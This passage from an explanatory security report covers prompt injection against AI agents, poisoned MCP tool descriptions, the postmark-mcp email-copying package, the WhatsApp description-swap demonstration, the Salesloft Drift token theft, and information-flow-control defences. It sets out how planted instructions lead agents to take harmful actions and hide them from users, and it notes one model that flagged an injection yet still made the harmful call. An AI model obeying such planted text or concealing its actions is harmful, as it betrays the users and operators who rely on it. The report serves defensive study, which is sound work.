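| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
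| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |

The best evidence for the model-centric approach is that the attack's success rate fell from 17.9% to zero on one test and from 10.0% to zero on the other between DeepSeek versions 4 and 4.1. The standing instruction is easy to add and also helped a great deal, usually with little effect on ordinary tasks. A company that chose Inkling without testing it would take a large and avoidable risk.

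However, these results cover only one attack. Reflection AI used the same message template against every model and did not adapt it when it failed. Zero successes in 949 runs would normally suggest a true success rate below about 0.3%, but only for that message on similar tasks. The security company Gray Swan tested Beam with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but the attacker eventually succeeded in most scenarios. Gray Swan had trained this attacker against Claude models, so its results are a poor basis for comparing Beam with those models.

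Resistance also varies with the kind of instruction. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) planted instructions in documents that models use to produce compliance records. Claude Sonnet 5 never obeyed instructions to override its task and obeyed only 2% of those to reveal data. Its average across all kinds was 10.7%, so some other kind must have worked much more often. The average for GPT-4o, a much older model, was 55.8%. An operator who tests only one kind of injection may therefore underestimate a model's vulnerability to the others.

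In SearchLeak, the attacker's words reached the model as the user's request. Training and standing instructions of this sort teach a model to obey its user and distrust everything else. Reflection AI's instruction, for example, makes the user's request the only trusted source of intent. A model that perfectly ignored instructions in retrieved documents might therefore still have searched the mailbox as requested. The application would have to establish whether the user had written the request.

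### The limits of injection classifiers

Operators can also put a separate classifier in front of the model, as Microsoft did. A classifier can stop known attacks with little computation, but its main weakness, as EchoLeak showed, is that an attacker can make an instruction look like ordinary correspondence. Defences that do well in tests can still fail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to a defence, easily got past defences that had reported attack success rates of zero.

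Because attacks are rare, it is hard to compensate by making the classifier stricter. Suppose a company receives a million outside emails a month, ten of which contain injected instructions. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one ordinary email in a thousand will raise about 1,009 alarms, only nine of them genuine. If the company blocks every flagged email, it will lose about a thousand legitimate ones. If it asks people to review the flagged emails, the reviewers will soon expect every alarm to be false. The classifier also misses the tenth injection, perhaps because its author wrote it more carefully.

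### When attackers can retry

Dziemian and colleagues studied a public competition that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, several AI companies and CAISI, the AI centre at NIST. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, most of them from 2025. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* confirms that participants hijacked every model at least once.

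In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model both took the harmful action and hid it from the user. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A planted instruction makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline.

By this measure, success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are lower than the rates of hijacking itself because a successful attack also had to hide the action. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those its answer also met the competition's conditions. However, participants could see the conversation their text would enter and knew exactly which action to aim for, whereas a real attacker would have to find this out or guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat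 the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind.

An attacker whose attempts succeed only 0.5% of the time can keep trying. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success would follow the same formula as the chance of finding at least one triggered request in a sample. It would be 63% after 200 attempts and over 99% after 1,000. Companies that process thousands of outside emails a day give attackers many opportunities to try.

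Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can greatly exaggerate the risk. VentureBeat reports that in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. At that rate, the formula predicts a 98% chance of success after 20 attempts, but the measured rate after 200 was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Evidently, an attack succeeds quickly in some situations and keeps failing in others. Newer models are also much harder to hijack, and a single attempt succeeded only 0.43% of the time when Claude Mythos Preview operated a computer.

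The competition had a similar pattern. Participants attacked Opus 4.5 successfully in only 13 of 37 scenarios, despite about 12,000 attempts. But the number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. A company can't tell from an average rate whether its own assistant resembles the 13 scenarios or the other 24, so it would have to test that assistant with its actual tools and permissions.

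An attacker's failures, such as a run of failed tool calls, may not give the company advance warning, because they may happen somewhere else. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% succeeded. An attack developed against one model can therefore work the first time it reaches another, with no earlier attempts in the victim's logs.

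## Third-party tools that turn against the people using them

The text behind the Copilot attacks came from strangers. A company chooses its tools and tends to trust them more, but its AI application knows little about them. When the application connects to an MCP server, the server sends a list of its tools, giving each one's name, a description in ordinary language and a format for requests, such as the recipient, subject and body of an email. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) explains that applications copy this list unchanged into the model's context, and that the protocol does not restrict what a description may contain. The model uses the list to choose a tool and fill in a request, but it does not normally see the program that carries out the request.

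A malicious tool author can therefore attack in two ways. They can change the program so that the tool does something the model didn't request, or they can put instructions in the tool's description that lead the model to make requests the user didn't want. The second method is a form of indirect prompt injection. It can work even if the model never uses the malicious tool, because the description is still in the model's context.

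### An email tool that copied every message

Postmark delivers email for other companies' software. It offered an MCP server through the code-sharing site GitHub but had not published it on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. In September 2025 an outside developer published a copy there as postmark-mcp. According to the security company Koi, which discovered the attack, the first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address.

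The postmark-mcp package became malicious two days after its first release, although Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before this happens. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to 15 September, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. By 25 September the developer had deleted the package, after Koi asked for an explanation. Postmark's name and the developer's other projects probably did more to win people's trust than the two days without malicious code.

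The Hacker News reports that the package had 1,643 downloads in total. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week and guesses that a fifth of those were in active use, at 300 organisations that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. That would mean 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day, but only the download figures are measurements.

Postmark said that it had "absolutely nothing to do with this package" and that its own services were unaffected. It told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email. The package had been deleted from npm, but existing installations could still copy mail.

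Suppose the pump company's assistant had used this package to tell the warehouse about Ines's delivery. The model would have chosen the right tool and entered the right recipient, and the warehouse would have received the message. In the code Snyk published, the tool returns a success message that lists the recipient and subject but not the copy. Everything the model read would have been the same as with a tool that sent no copy, so its accuracy, confidence and task completion rate would not have changed.

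A trace of the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls would have looked normal too. The version number could also mislead, because version 1.0.18 identified itself to AI applications as version 1.0.0. The network log would have helped little more, because the tool passed each message, with the extra recipient, to Postmark's genuine service using the customer's own access token. As in EchoLeak, the connection went to an expected destination, and a legitimate service then passed the data to the attacker. The email logs would show the extra recipient, but Koi found the attack when its software flagged a change in the package's behaviour between versions.

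### A description that changed after approval

The other opening had become public five months earlier, on 1 April, when Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for instructions hidden in a tool's description. It pointed out that applications typically showed users a simplified description while the model received the full text.

Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) showed how a tool's description could change after the user had approved it. The researchers connected an assistant to a trusted WhatsApp tool and to a second server, which offered a tool for trivial facts. The second server sent a harmless description the first time it started, but the next time it sent one with instructions about the WhatsApp tool. When the user asked the assistant to send a message, it sent the message to the attacker's number, along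 with the user's earlier chats.

The facts tool never ran, so a log of tool calls would have shown only the trusted WhatsApp tool, and isolating the malicious program from the rest of the computer would not have helped. The assistant asked the user to confirm the message, but the confirmation window showed an unfamiliar number and only part of the text.

The two attacks leave evidence in different places. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the tool call did not match the user's request, though the tool carried out the call as written. An operator could find this mismatch in an ordinary trace, which contains both the request and the tool call. With postmark-mcp, the tool call matched the request, but the result differed from what the call specified. Finding that requires a record from outside the AI application, such as the mail service's log.

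### How often models follow poisoned descriptions

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, measured how often models follow malicious instructions in tool descriptions. They wrote 1,348 test cases using 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Each case combined a harmless request with an extra tool whose description contained a malicious instruction. An attack counted as successful if the model proposed using one of the server's legitimate tools to carry out the instruction. Across 20 model configurations, the average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. No model refused in more than 3% of cases.

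Instructions that altered a detail of a legitimate request, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded most often, at a rate of 46.7%. These may be the hardest for a model to notice, because the user did want that tool to be used. More capable models were often easier to mislead, apparently because they were better at following instructions. The attack success rate against Qwen3-8B rose from 14.0% to 41.8% when the model reasoned before acting.

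More capable models are not necessarily more vulnerable. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models with 45 attacks across 12 frameworks, the software libraries that connect models to tools. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the 9,215 runs that produced a result. The rate was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% for GPT-5.5 and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Anthropic's newer models did far better than its older ones, which had rates of 12.5% and 14.5%. Mistral's rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3.

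A low attack success rate does not always mean that a model recognises attacks. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox but only 3.6% of the time in Shaikh and Montaruli's study. The attacks differed, and the model versions may have too. Shaikh and Montaruli also did not measure how well the models completed tasks without an attack, so a model that was bad at using tools could have looked secure.

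Shaikh and Montaruli ran the tools, whereas Wang and colleagues counted proposed tool calls. They planted a file containing a secret and set up a server to record anything that reached it. Of the 2,113 successful attacks, 255 delivered the secret to that server and another 487 contacted it without the secret. Most of the rest involved a call to one of the attacker's own tools, which in the experiment only recorded the call. Confirmed theft therefore occurred in 2.8% of all runs. The true danger is higher, since a real attacker's tool could have passed on whatever it received.

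Some models' answers contained useful evidence of the attack. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description, and an operator who logged such refusals would learn which server to investigate. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded only ten times, but in four of those cases the model identified the prompt injection and still made the harmful call. An alert based on the model's words would therefore have to block the call as well as record the warning.

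The choice of framework made little difference. Nine of the 12 had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none checked descriptions for instructions or compared them between sessions. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, largely because it rejects a tool with the same name as an existing one. The rate for AG2 was 4.6% because its software rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks required. Neither behaviour was designed as a defence against poisoned descriptions.

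Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them. The developers of MCP's own software kit replied that applications should review tool calls. LangChain said its library should pass descriptions on exactly as it receives them. Microsoft and deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, replied that anyone who connects a server has chosen to trust it, although deepset agreed to make this clearer in its documentation. This argument is reasonable for a server a company wrote itself, but much less convincing for a public server, because approval on the first day also covers whatever the server sends later.

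### What researchers found in public registries

Poisoned descriptions seem to be much rarer in practice than in tests. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and scanned the source code of 14,353. The scan found no openly malicious descriptions. When a sample of *n* contains no cases, the 95% upper limit on the true share is

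$$\frac{1.96^2}{n+1.96^2}=\frac{3.84}{14{,}353+3.84}\approx 0.027\%$$

This assumes that the scanner recognises every poisoned description. Kraishan checked the scanner's other findings by hand, but it found nothing in this category to check. In a separate test by Shaikh and Montaruli, a simple scanner for suspicious wording caught only 20 of 45 attacks. If Kraishan's scanner missed as large a share, the upper limit would still be only about 0.06%. The scan covered published code, which may differ from what a live server sends.

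Earlier surveys produced higher figures. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 1,899 servers that found tool poisoning in 5.5%. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) searched four other registries and found 833 vulnerable servers, but only 18 with suspicious names or descriptions. In five cases, the developers had apparently mentioned another tool without realising that this could confuse a model. The surveys may therefore disagree largely because their scanners count different things as poisoning.

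Kraishan's more worrying finding is how often servers change. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their registry description, packages or network address. In 40.6%, a description or destination had changed while the identifying names stayed the same. The remote address of 370 servers had moved to a different host. Kraishan believes most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an AI application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry doesn't store tool descriptions, so nobody can use it to find out when one changed.

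Servers can also disappear. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested live servers on the internet and found that 41.6% were gone about three days later. An investigator may have nothing to examine unless the company kept a copy of what the server sent.

The clearest evidence of deliberate attacks comes from marketplaces for skills, which are packages of written instructions and small programs that extend an AI agent. Unlike a remote MCP server, a skill runs on the user's computer with the user's privileges. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026. A scan of the skills' text and code flagged 4,287. The researchers ran those in isolated environments with fake passwords, recorded their network traffic and file access, and reviewed the 762 that did something suspicious. They confirmed that 157 were malicious, about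 one in 630 of those examined. One actor, who impersonated well-known brands, produced 54.1% of the malicious skills. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

Only 3.7% of the flagged skills turned out to be malicious, so scanning alone would have been a poor guide. The count of malicious skills is probably too low, because the researchers did not run the 94,093 skills that passed the scan. *Technical Report* (2026) reports another 76 confirmed malicious skills on the ClawHub marketplace, counting republished copies separately, and predicts that this number will be out of date by publication.

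A count of malicious skills also leaves out harmless ones that could do great damage if they changed. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) argues for measuring what a skill can do separately from what its author intends. The last harmless version of postmark-mcp would have passed a test of intent, even though it already handled every email its users sent through it.

### What version and description checks can catch

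Invariant Labs recommended pinning, which means fixing the version of a server and its tools so they cannot change without the user's agreement. A company that had pinned postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would have kept the harmless code. Pinning also stops security fixes from arriving automatically, so somebody has to review and install each update. If the company starts with a bad version, pinning keeps it in place.

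Pinning the version would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack, because the same program sent both descriptions. To detect that change, the application has to store a hash of each description when the user approves it and compare the hash in every session. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend this and expect the delay to be negligible. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced a scanner that looks for both poisoned and changed descriptions. Neither check would have detected the attack in postmark-mcp, which was in the code. *MCP-38* (2026), a threat catalogue, lists other attacks that can leave the description unchanged, such as compromising a component the server depends on.

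Shaikh and Montaruli also suggest that publishers sign their tool definitions cryptographically. A signature proves who published a definition and that nobody has altered it since. It could have shown users that postmark-mcp did not come from Postmark, if they knew which signature to expect. But a malicious developer can also sign a malicious tool, so a signature does not show that the developer is honest.

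The table compares these checks, along with the two comparisons between request, tool call and result.

| Check | Hidden copy in postmark-mcp | Changed description in the WhatsApp demonstration | Remote server moved to another host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned package version | Keeps the earlier code | No effect | No effect on code that runs elsewhere |
| Pinned host address | No effect | No effect | Detects the move |
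| Hash of the description | Matches | Differs | Differs only if the description changed |
| User's request and tool call | Match | Differ | Match unless the new host misleads the model |
| Tool call and result | Differ | Match | Match unless the new code does something else |

Once a check detects a change, somebody has to decide whether to accept it. Kraishan recommends asking for the user's approval again when a server moves to another host. The workload depends on how often servers change. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) followed the public registry for 89 days and found that 3.3% of server descriptions changed within 30 days, while 11.9% of entries changed in some way. A company with 20 typical servers would have to review between one and three changes a month. That seems manageable, but the tool descriptions that models read may change more often than the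 short registry summaries Bharti measured.

It is better to recheck servers whenever a hash changes, and to go through the full list periodically, than to save work by rechecking only the servers that change most. Bharti found that rechecking the top 5% would have caught only about a fifth of later description changes among servers already in the registry.

How well users can judge a request depends on what the screen shows them. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the user approved the harmful message because the window did not make the problem obvious. A warning that a description has changed should therefore show the old and new text in full. Scanning the new text first could draw attention to suspicious passages, but it also creates false alarms. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions, six of them because they included instructions on when the model should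 use another tool.

A different approach is to test what the tool does. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a system that sends a tool the same test requests at different times and compares the responses. In an experiment where tools changed after approval, it reduced the number of corrupted calls from 93 to 20. Some harmless tools fail the comparison because their responses normally change, such as one that reports current weather. The comparison can also miss malicious tools, and it probably would have missed postmark-mcp, whose replies did not mention the hidden copy.

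Finding that copy required comparing the tool call with what the tool sent out. Shaikh and Montaruli checked tool calls against the log of the server they had set up to receive stolen data. Liu and colleagues ran skills in isolated environments and recorded their traffic. A company could test each update the same way before installing it, though this would add some delay and require maintaining a test environment. A short test can also miss code that delays its harmful behavior. Liu and colleagues stopped each run after 60 seconds, and the server in the WhatsApp demonstration was harmless until its second launch.

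Continuing the comparison after installation would cover such cases, but it requires access to the contents of the traffic or the logs of the service that receives it. A list of the services a tool contacts is not enough, because postmark-mcp contacted only the one it was supposed to use. Rules that check each tool call before it runs would also miss the hidden copy, because the tool's code added the extra recipient afterwards. The attack would have been easy to recognise in the mail service's log, which would have listed two addresses for Ines's message when the assistant had asked to send it to one.

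## Stolen access through a sales chatbot: the Salesloft Drift breach

The email tool that copied every message could send mail because it held its users' access tokens. In August 2025, a thief used stolen tokens to take customer records from many companies without a doctored tool. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. The Record reports that Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, had acquired Drift the year before. None of the first-hand accounts describes an attack on the chatbot's model.

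### What Drift's tokens allowed

Many of Drift's customers connected it to Salesforce, which companies use to keep records about their customers. Drift's *Salesforce Integration* advertises that the chatbot can greet visitors from important accounts with personal messages and pass them to the right salesperson. According to Drift's *Integration Settings, Mappings, and Errors, Oh My*, the chatbot sends leads, contacts, chat activity and booked meetings to Salesforce and, on some plans, receives lists of accounts.

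These connections used OAuth, a standard way to give one service access to another without sharing a password. An administrator signs in to Salesforce and approves Drift, and Salesforce issues an access token that Drift attaches to each later request. A refresh token lets Drift get new access tokens when old ones expire, so the connection can last long after the administrator approved it. Drift acts in Salesforce through an integration user, an account that the customer creates for software instead of a person. That account's permissions determine what Drift can access with the token.

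An ordinary access token works for anyone who holds it. Salesforce can check that the token is valid, but it cannot tell from the token alone whether Drift or a thief sent the request. The thief needs no password or second login code, and the activity appears in the logs under Drift's name. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) makes this point about malicious apps in a separate campaign, explaining that their activity "can look like it's from a trusted integration" because Salesforce itself issues the tokens.

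### What was known in August and what came later

On 26 August, Google's threat intelligence group published the first detailed account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The group reported that the thief had exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between about 8 and 18 August, then searched the data for passwords and keys to other services, which seem to have been the main target. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce.

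Accounts of the breach changed considerably over the following weeks. The later findings in the table come from Larsen and colleagues' update of 28 August and from Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which contains the notices Salesloft issued at the time and a summary of the investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm.

| Question | Account on 26 August | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
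| When did it begin? | Data theft from 8 August | Intrusion at Salesloft from 22 March |
| Which connections did it affect? | Only those to Salesforce | Also a few Google email accounts; all tokens stored in Drift potentially compromised |
| Where did the tokens come from? | Not explained | Drift's cloud environment at Amazon Web Services |
| Was it over? | No sign of continuing activity | Mandiant's timeline runs to 5 September, the day Salesloft took Drift offline |

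Between March and June, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account. They downloaded code, added a guest user and explored Salesloft's and Drift's systems before reaching the Amazon environment and taking the tokens. Mandiant's summary mentions stolen secrets and the use of Salesloft's GitHub access tokens, but does not explain how the attacker first got access. For months, the only evidence was in the supplier's systems, which Drift's customers could not inspect.

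The security company Zscaler also had to revise its own report of what the thief took. It updated *Salesloft Drift Supply Chain Incident* (Curry, 2025) twice in September to add information from support cases. Elastic, a search software company, received no notification that it was affected, but it investigated and found that the email connection had exposed one of its accounts.

The number of victims is uncertain. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* counts Okta, which sells login and identity software, among the 700, although the thief failed to get into Okta's Salesforce account. When the article appeared in September, nearly 40 companies had publicly reported that the attack had involved them.

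### What Cloudflare's records showed

The most detailed victim report comes from Cloudflare (2025), which runs a large network that delivers and protects websites. Cloudflare used Drift to let visitors contact the company, and Salesforce to manage customer support. The thief first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August and requested a list of its record types. Over the next two days, the thief examined the structure of support cases, counted accounts, contacts and users, and looked up how many requests Salesforce would allow. Nearly 48 hours later, the thief returned to count the support cases.

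On the morning of 17 August, the thief exported the text of the support cases, without attachments, from a new network address. The export took three minutes and 22 seconds, and the thief deleted the export job 24 seconds later. Cloudflare reconstructed the job from other logs, and Larsen and colleagues found that deleting jobs had not removed the logs at other companies either. Customers had sometimes pasted passwords or keys into their support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

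An alert could therefore have prevented the theft at any point in the four and a half days or so between the first login and the export. But Cloudflare began responding only on 23 August, after Salesforce and Salesloft notified it. The table shows how each kind of record could have helped.

| Record | What it showed | Weakness as a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Network origin | Two addresses that did not belong to Drift | The first was at Amazon, where Drift also ran its systems |
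| Software identifier | General scripting tools and a program linked to the attack | The sender chooses the identifier, so it is easy to fake |
| Query log | A survey of the account, followed by counts of its records | A count returns only a number, so the volume of data is small |
| Export job | A bulk copy of the support cases | The job took minutes, and the thief deleted it |
| Supplier's logs | Activity before the tokens were used at Cloudflare | Cloudflare did not hold them |

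The obvious safeguard, an alert for large exports, would probably have been read only after the data was gone. It might have gone off on 13 August, when one broad query returned a larger amount of data. However, Cloudflare believes that the thief looked up the request limits to avoid detection, and a thief who knows a threshold can stay below it. The order of the queries was more revealing, because a chatbot that had worked with the same account for months would have little reason to survey the account's contents and then count its support cases.

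Some companies would have had much less to examine. According to Salesforce's *Learn the Core Concepts of Event Monitoring*, customers on its main plans get a daily log of logins and total programmatic use at no extra charge, but Salesforce stores it for only one day. A log of individual requests requires a paid licence. On those terms, a company that heard about the breach on 23 August would have lost its free logs from the 12th unless it had copied them elsewhere.

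Paid logs last longer, with a limit of 30 days in an older version of Salesforce's documentation and a default of one year in the current *Using Event Monitoring*. The older document also warns that outages and system moves can cause gaps in the logs. Larsen and colleagues advised companies to ask Salesforce for the exact queries the thief had run, so even a customer with logs might have needed the provider's help. Cloudflare considers records of traffic between two outside services essential but found that they can be difficult to capture.

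### Nothing unusual in the chatbot's answers

A record of Drift's conversations would not have filled these gaps. The thief sent requests straight to Salesforce, so visitors could still ask Drift questions and get the same answers as before. In the backdoor example, a reviewer with enough time could have found even the rare triggered requests, but here the model received no malicious requests. Perfect measurements of its accuracy and confidence would also have revealed nothing about the theft.

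A trace of each chat, including the chatbot's own requests to Salesforce, would also have looked normal. The useful evidence was in Salesforce's log, which contained requests made with Drift's token that Drift had not sent. An investigator with both the traces and Salesforce's log could look for requests that appeared only in the log. Drift's customers could use Salesforce's log alone if they knew which network addresses Drift used, by looking for requests from other addresses.

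### Restricting an account that belongs to software

Okta had used those addresses to restrict access before the attack. *The Salesloft incident* (Okta, 2025) reports that someone tried to use a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account, and that Salesforce refused the connection because it came from an unauthorised address. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that the company's logs showed a short burst of attempts, after which the attacker apparently moved on.

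This kind of rule suits software better than people, because a supplier's servers usually connect from a small, stable set of addresses, while an employee may log in from home, a hotel or a phone. Clari/Salesloft advised customers to treat any successful use of a Drift token from an unlisted address as suspicious. Alerts for such use should rarely be false if the supplier keeps its list up to date. Okta states that Drift had made its addresses available before the attack, so other customers could have used the same rule.

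Zscaler, by contrast, had data stolen. It had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons, but left the token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still depended on it. Sam Curry, its security chief, told CyberScoop that Salesforce first warned the company a week after the theft ended. Zscaler then revoked the token. Since the company no longer used Drift, someone should have questioned any activity by Drift's account after July. To notice it, they would have needed a list of the software accounts in use, with an owner and an end date for each.

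Bradbury said that restricting access by address took days or weeks of testing and investigation for each connection, and many online services don't offer the feature. Another option is to bind a token to the program that requested it. The program must prove with each request that it holds a secret cryptographic key, so a copied token is useless by itself. Okta sells products that support this method and has a commercial interest in recommending it, but the address rule alone protected Okta in this breach.

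Neither measure would reliably stop an attacker who could send requests from inside the supplier's systems. The Drift attacker had reached the supplier's cloud environment and might have been able to send requests from there if the tokens had not worked elsewhere. Limiting what the token's account could read would still have reduced the damage, and companies can do this even when they cannot restrict where a token works. Drift does not mention support cases when describing the records it exchanges with Salesforce, yet the attacker could use its token to export all of Cloudflare's support cases.

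### Is this a matter for AI monitoring?

A security engineer could reasonably object that this was ordinary supplier security. The attacker stole access tokens from one company and used them at others, and the same attack would have worked if Drift had been an online calendar. Similar thefts that autumn support this view. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) describes how attackers compromised Gainsight, a maker of customer-management software, and reused its tokens to enter Salesforce accounts. Okta mentions access to the tokens of more than 200 organisations. The FBI alert describes another group that obtained Salesforce data by phoning employees and posing as technical support, which required no AI product.

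The remedies are also ordinary ones that predate AI chatbots, namely address restrictions, limited permissions and the removal of old tokens. But a standard supplier review did not prevent the breach. Curry said Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire and probably hundreds of others. The questionnaire assessed the supplier but did not cover how its token was later used, which is where the theft was visible.

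One reply to the objection is that AI products add more of these connections and often hold broad, long-lived permissions. An assistant that only answers questions needs little access, but one that works in a user's email, calendar and documents needs permission for each. The Drift breach partly supports this reply. Customers had connected Drift to several services, and one intrusion put all their stored tokens at risk. Zscaler's token also remained valid after the company stopped using Drift. But Gainsight's tokens gave attackers similar opportunities, so neither the number of connections nor the long-lived permissions are specific to AI.

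A breach disclosed in April 2026 is a better example because the product's AI agents needed the permissions to do their work. Context.ai had offered an office suite whose agents could act in users' other applications. Its *Security Update* (2026) reports that an intruder probably stole some users' OAuth tokens and used one to enter the Google workspace of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. Vercel was not a customer, but at least one employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. According to Trend Micro, the intrusion began with malware at Context.ai in about February. Vercel (2026) states that the attacker took over the employee's Google account, used it to enter Vercel's systems and read customers' settings, some of which contained passwords and keys. Context.ai had detected an intrusion in March that it believed it had stopped, but it learned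 of the token theft only after Vercel shared information in April. Vercel found more affected accounts by searching its logs for requests to its network and for programs reading those settings, and it closed the incident on 16 October.

This case shows how one employee's decision can give an AI agent broad permissions within a company. Two breaches don't establish that AI products generally have more connections or broader permissions than other business software. Testing that would require comparing both kinds of software across many companies, including how long their tokens remain active.

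The objection is therefore right about the cause of the Drift breach and most of the remedies, but it doesn't justify leaving the chatbot's accounts out of monitoring. An AI team that watches only the model and a security team that watches only employees' logins could both miss a stranger using a stolen token. Vercel's experience shows that it can also be hard to keep a complete list of software accounts. Drift's customers had chosen it as a supplier, but a list based on Vercel's purchasing records would not have included Context.ai.

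## Tracking where data came from before a tool call is allowed

Okta's address rule stopped the Drift thief because the requests came from an unfamiliar address. It would not stop an assistant that follows an instruction in a stranger's email, since the assistant sends its request from the usual address with its own token. The request differs from a legitimate one only in that a stranger's text led to it. Information-flow control tracks this history by attaching labels to data and using them to decide where the data may go and what it may influence. Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of the method in 1976. It works without anyone recognising an attack, as long as the software records where each piece of data came from.

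### Labels for trust and secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a version developed at Microsoft in which each label has two parts. The integrity part is U (untrusted) if an outsider could have written or altered the data, and T (trusted) otherwise. The confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the data.

When software combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both sources were, and only people who may read both sources may read it. For data with integrity *i* and readers *R*, the rule is

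$$(i_1,R_1)\sqcup(i_2,R_2)=(i_1\sqcup i_2,\;R_1\cap R_2)$$

Here T ⊔ T is T, and any combination that includes U is U. Any passage in the context may influence what the model writes, so the software labels the output with the combination of all the labels in the context.

Two rules then decide whether a tool call may run:

- **Action rule:** a consequential call, such as a payment, may run only if the decision to make it, and every argument that matters, is trusted.
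- **Secrecy rule:** a call that sends data out may run only if every recipient is among the data's permitted readers.

The secrecy rule limits the damage an injected instruction can do, but an attacker could still trigger messages between people who are allowed to read the contents. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) apply the action rule to consequential tools in general, but they allow a call that sends data out if it satisfies either rule. A user can then deliberately share a private file with someone new, but a stranger's email can't cause the assistant to do so.

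### An outside email asks for a file

Suppose Ines asks the assistant what is in her new mail. One email, from an unknown sender, contains an instruction to forward the company's price file, which lists what the company pays each supplier. The table shows what happens when the assistant has labels but no other protection.

| Step | Label of the new item | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
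| Ines's request arrives | Trusted; anyone may read it | Trusted; anyone |
| The assistant fetches the email | Untrusted; Ines and the sender | Untrusted; Ines and the sender |
| The model follows the email and opens the price file | Trusted; Ines and her manager | Untrusted; Ines only |
| The model proposes sending the file to the sender | Untrusted; Ines only | The software blocks the call |

The call fails the action rule because the stranger's email was in the context when the model proposed it. It fails the secrecy rule because the sender is not a permitted reader. Neither check depends on the email's wording, so the call would still fail if the email were more persuasive.

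The same rules also block a lot of ordinary work. If Ines wants to send the warehouse the delivery date from a supplier's email, the context becomes untrusted as soon as the model reads that email, so the message fails both rules. David C's suggestion to lower the assistant's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text had the same drawback. When Costa and colleagues added label checks to an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, the share of simulated banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, are meant to allow such tasks by keeping outside text away from the model that chooses the actions.

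### CaMeL: planning before reading

Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich developed CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that it extends Willison's own 2023 proposal to divide an assistant's work between two models. For Ines's request about the delivery date, it would work like this:

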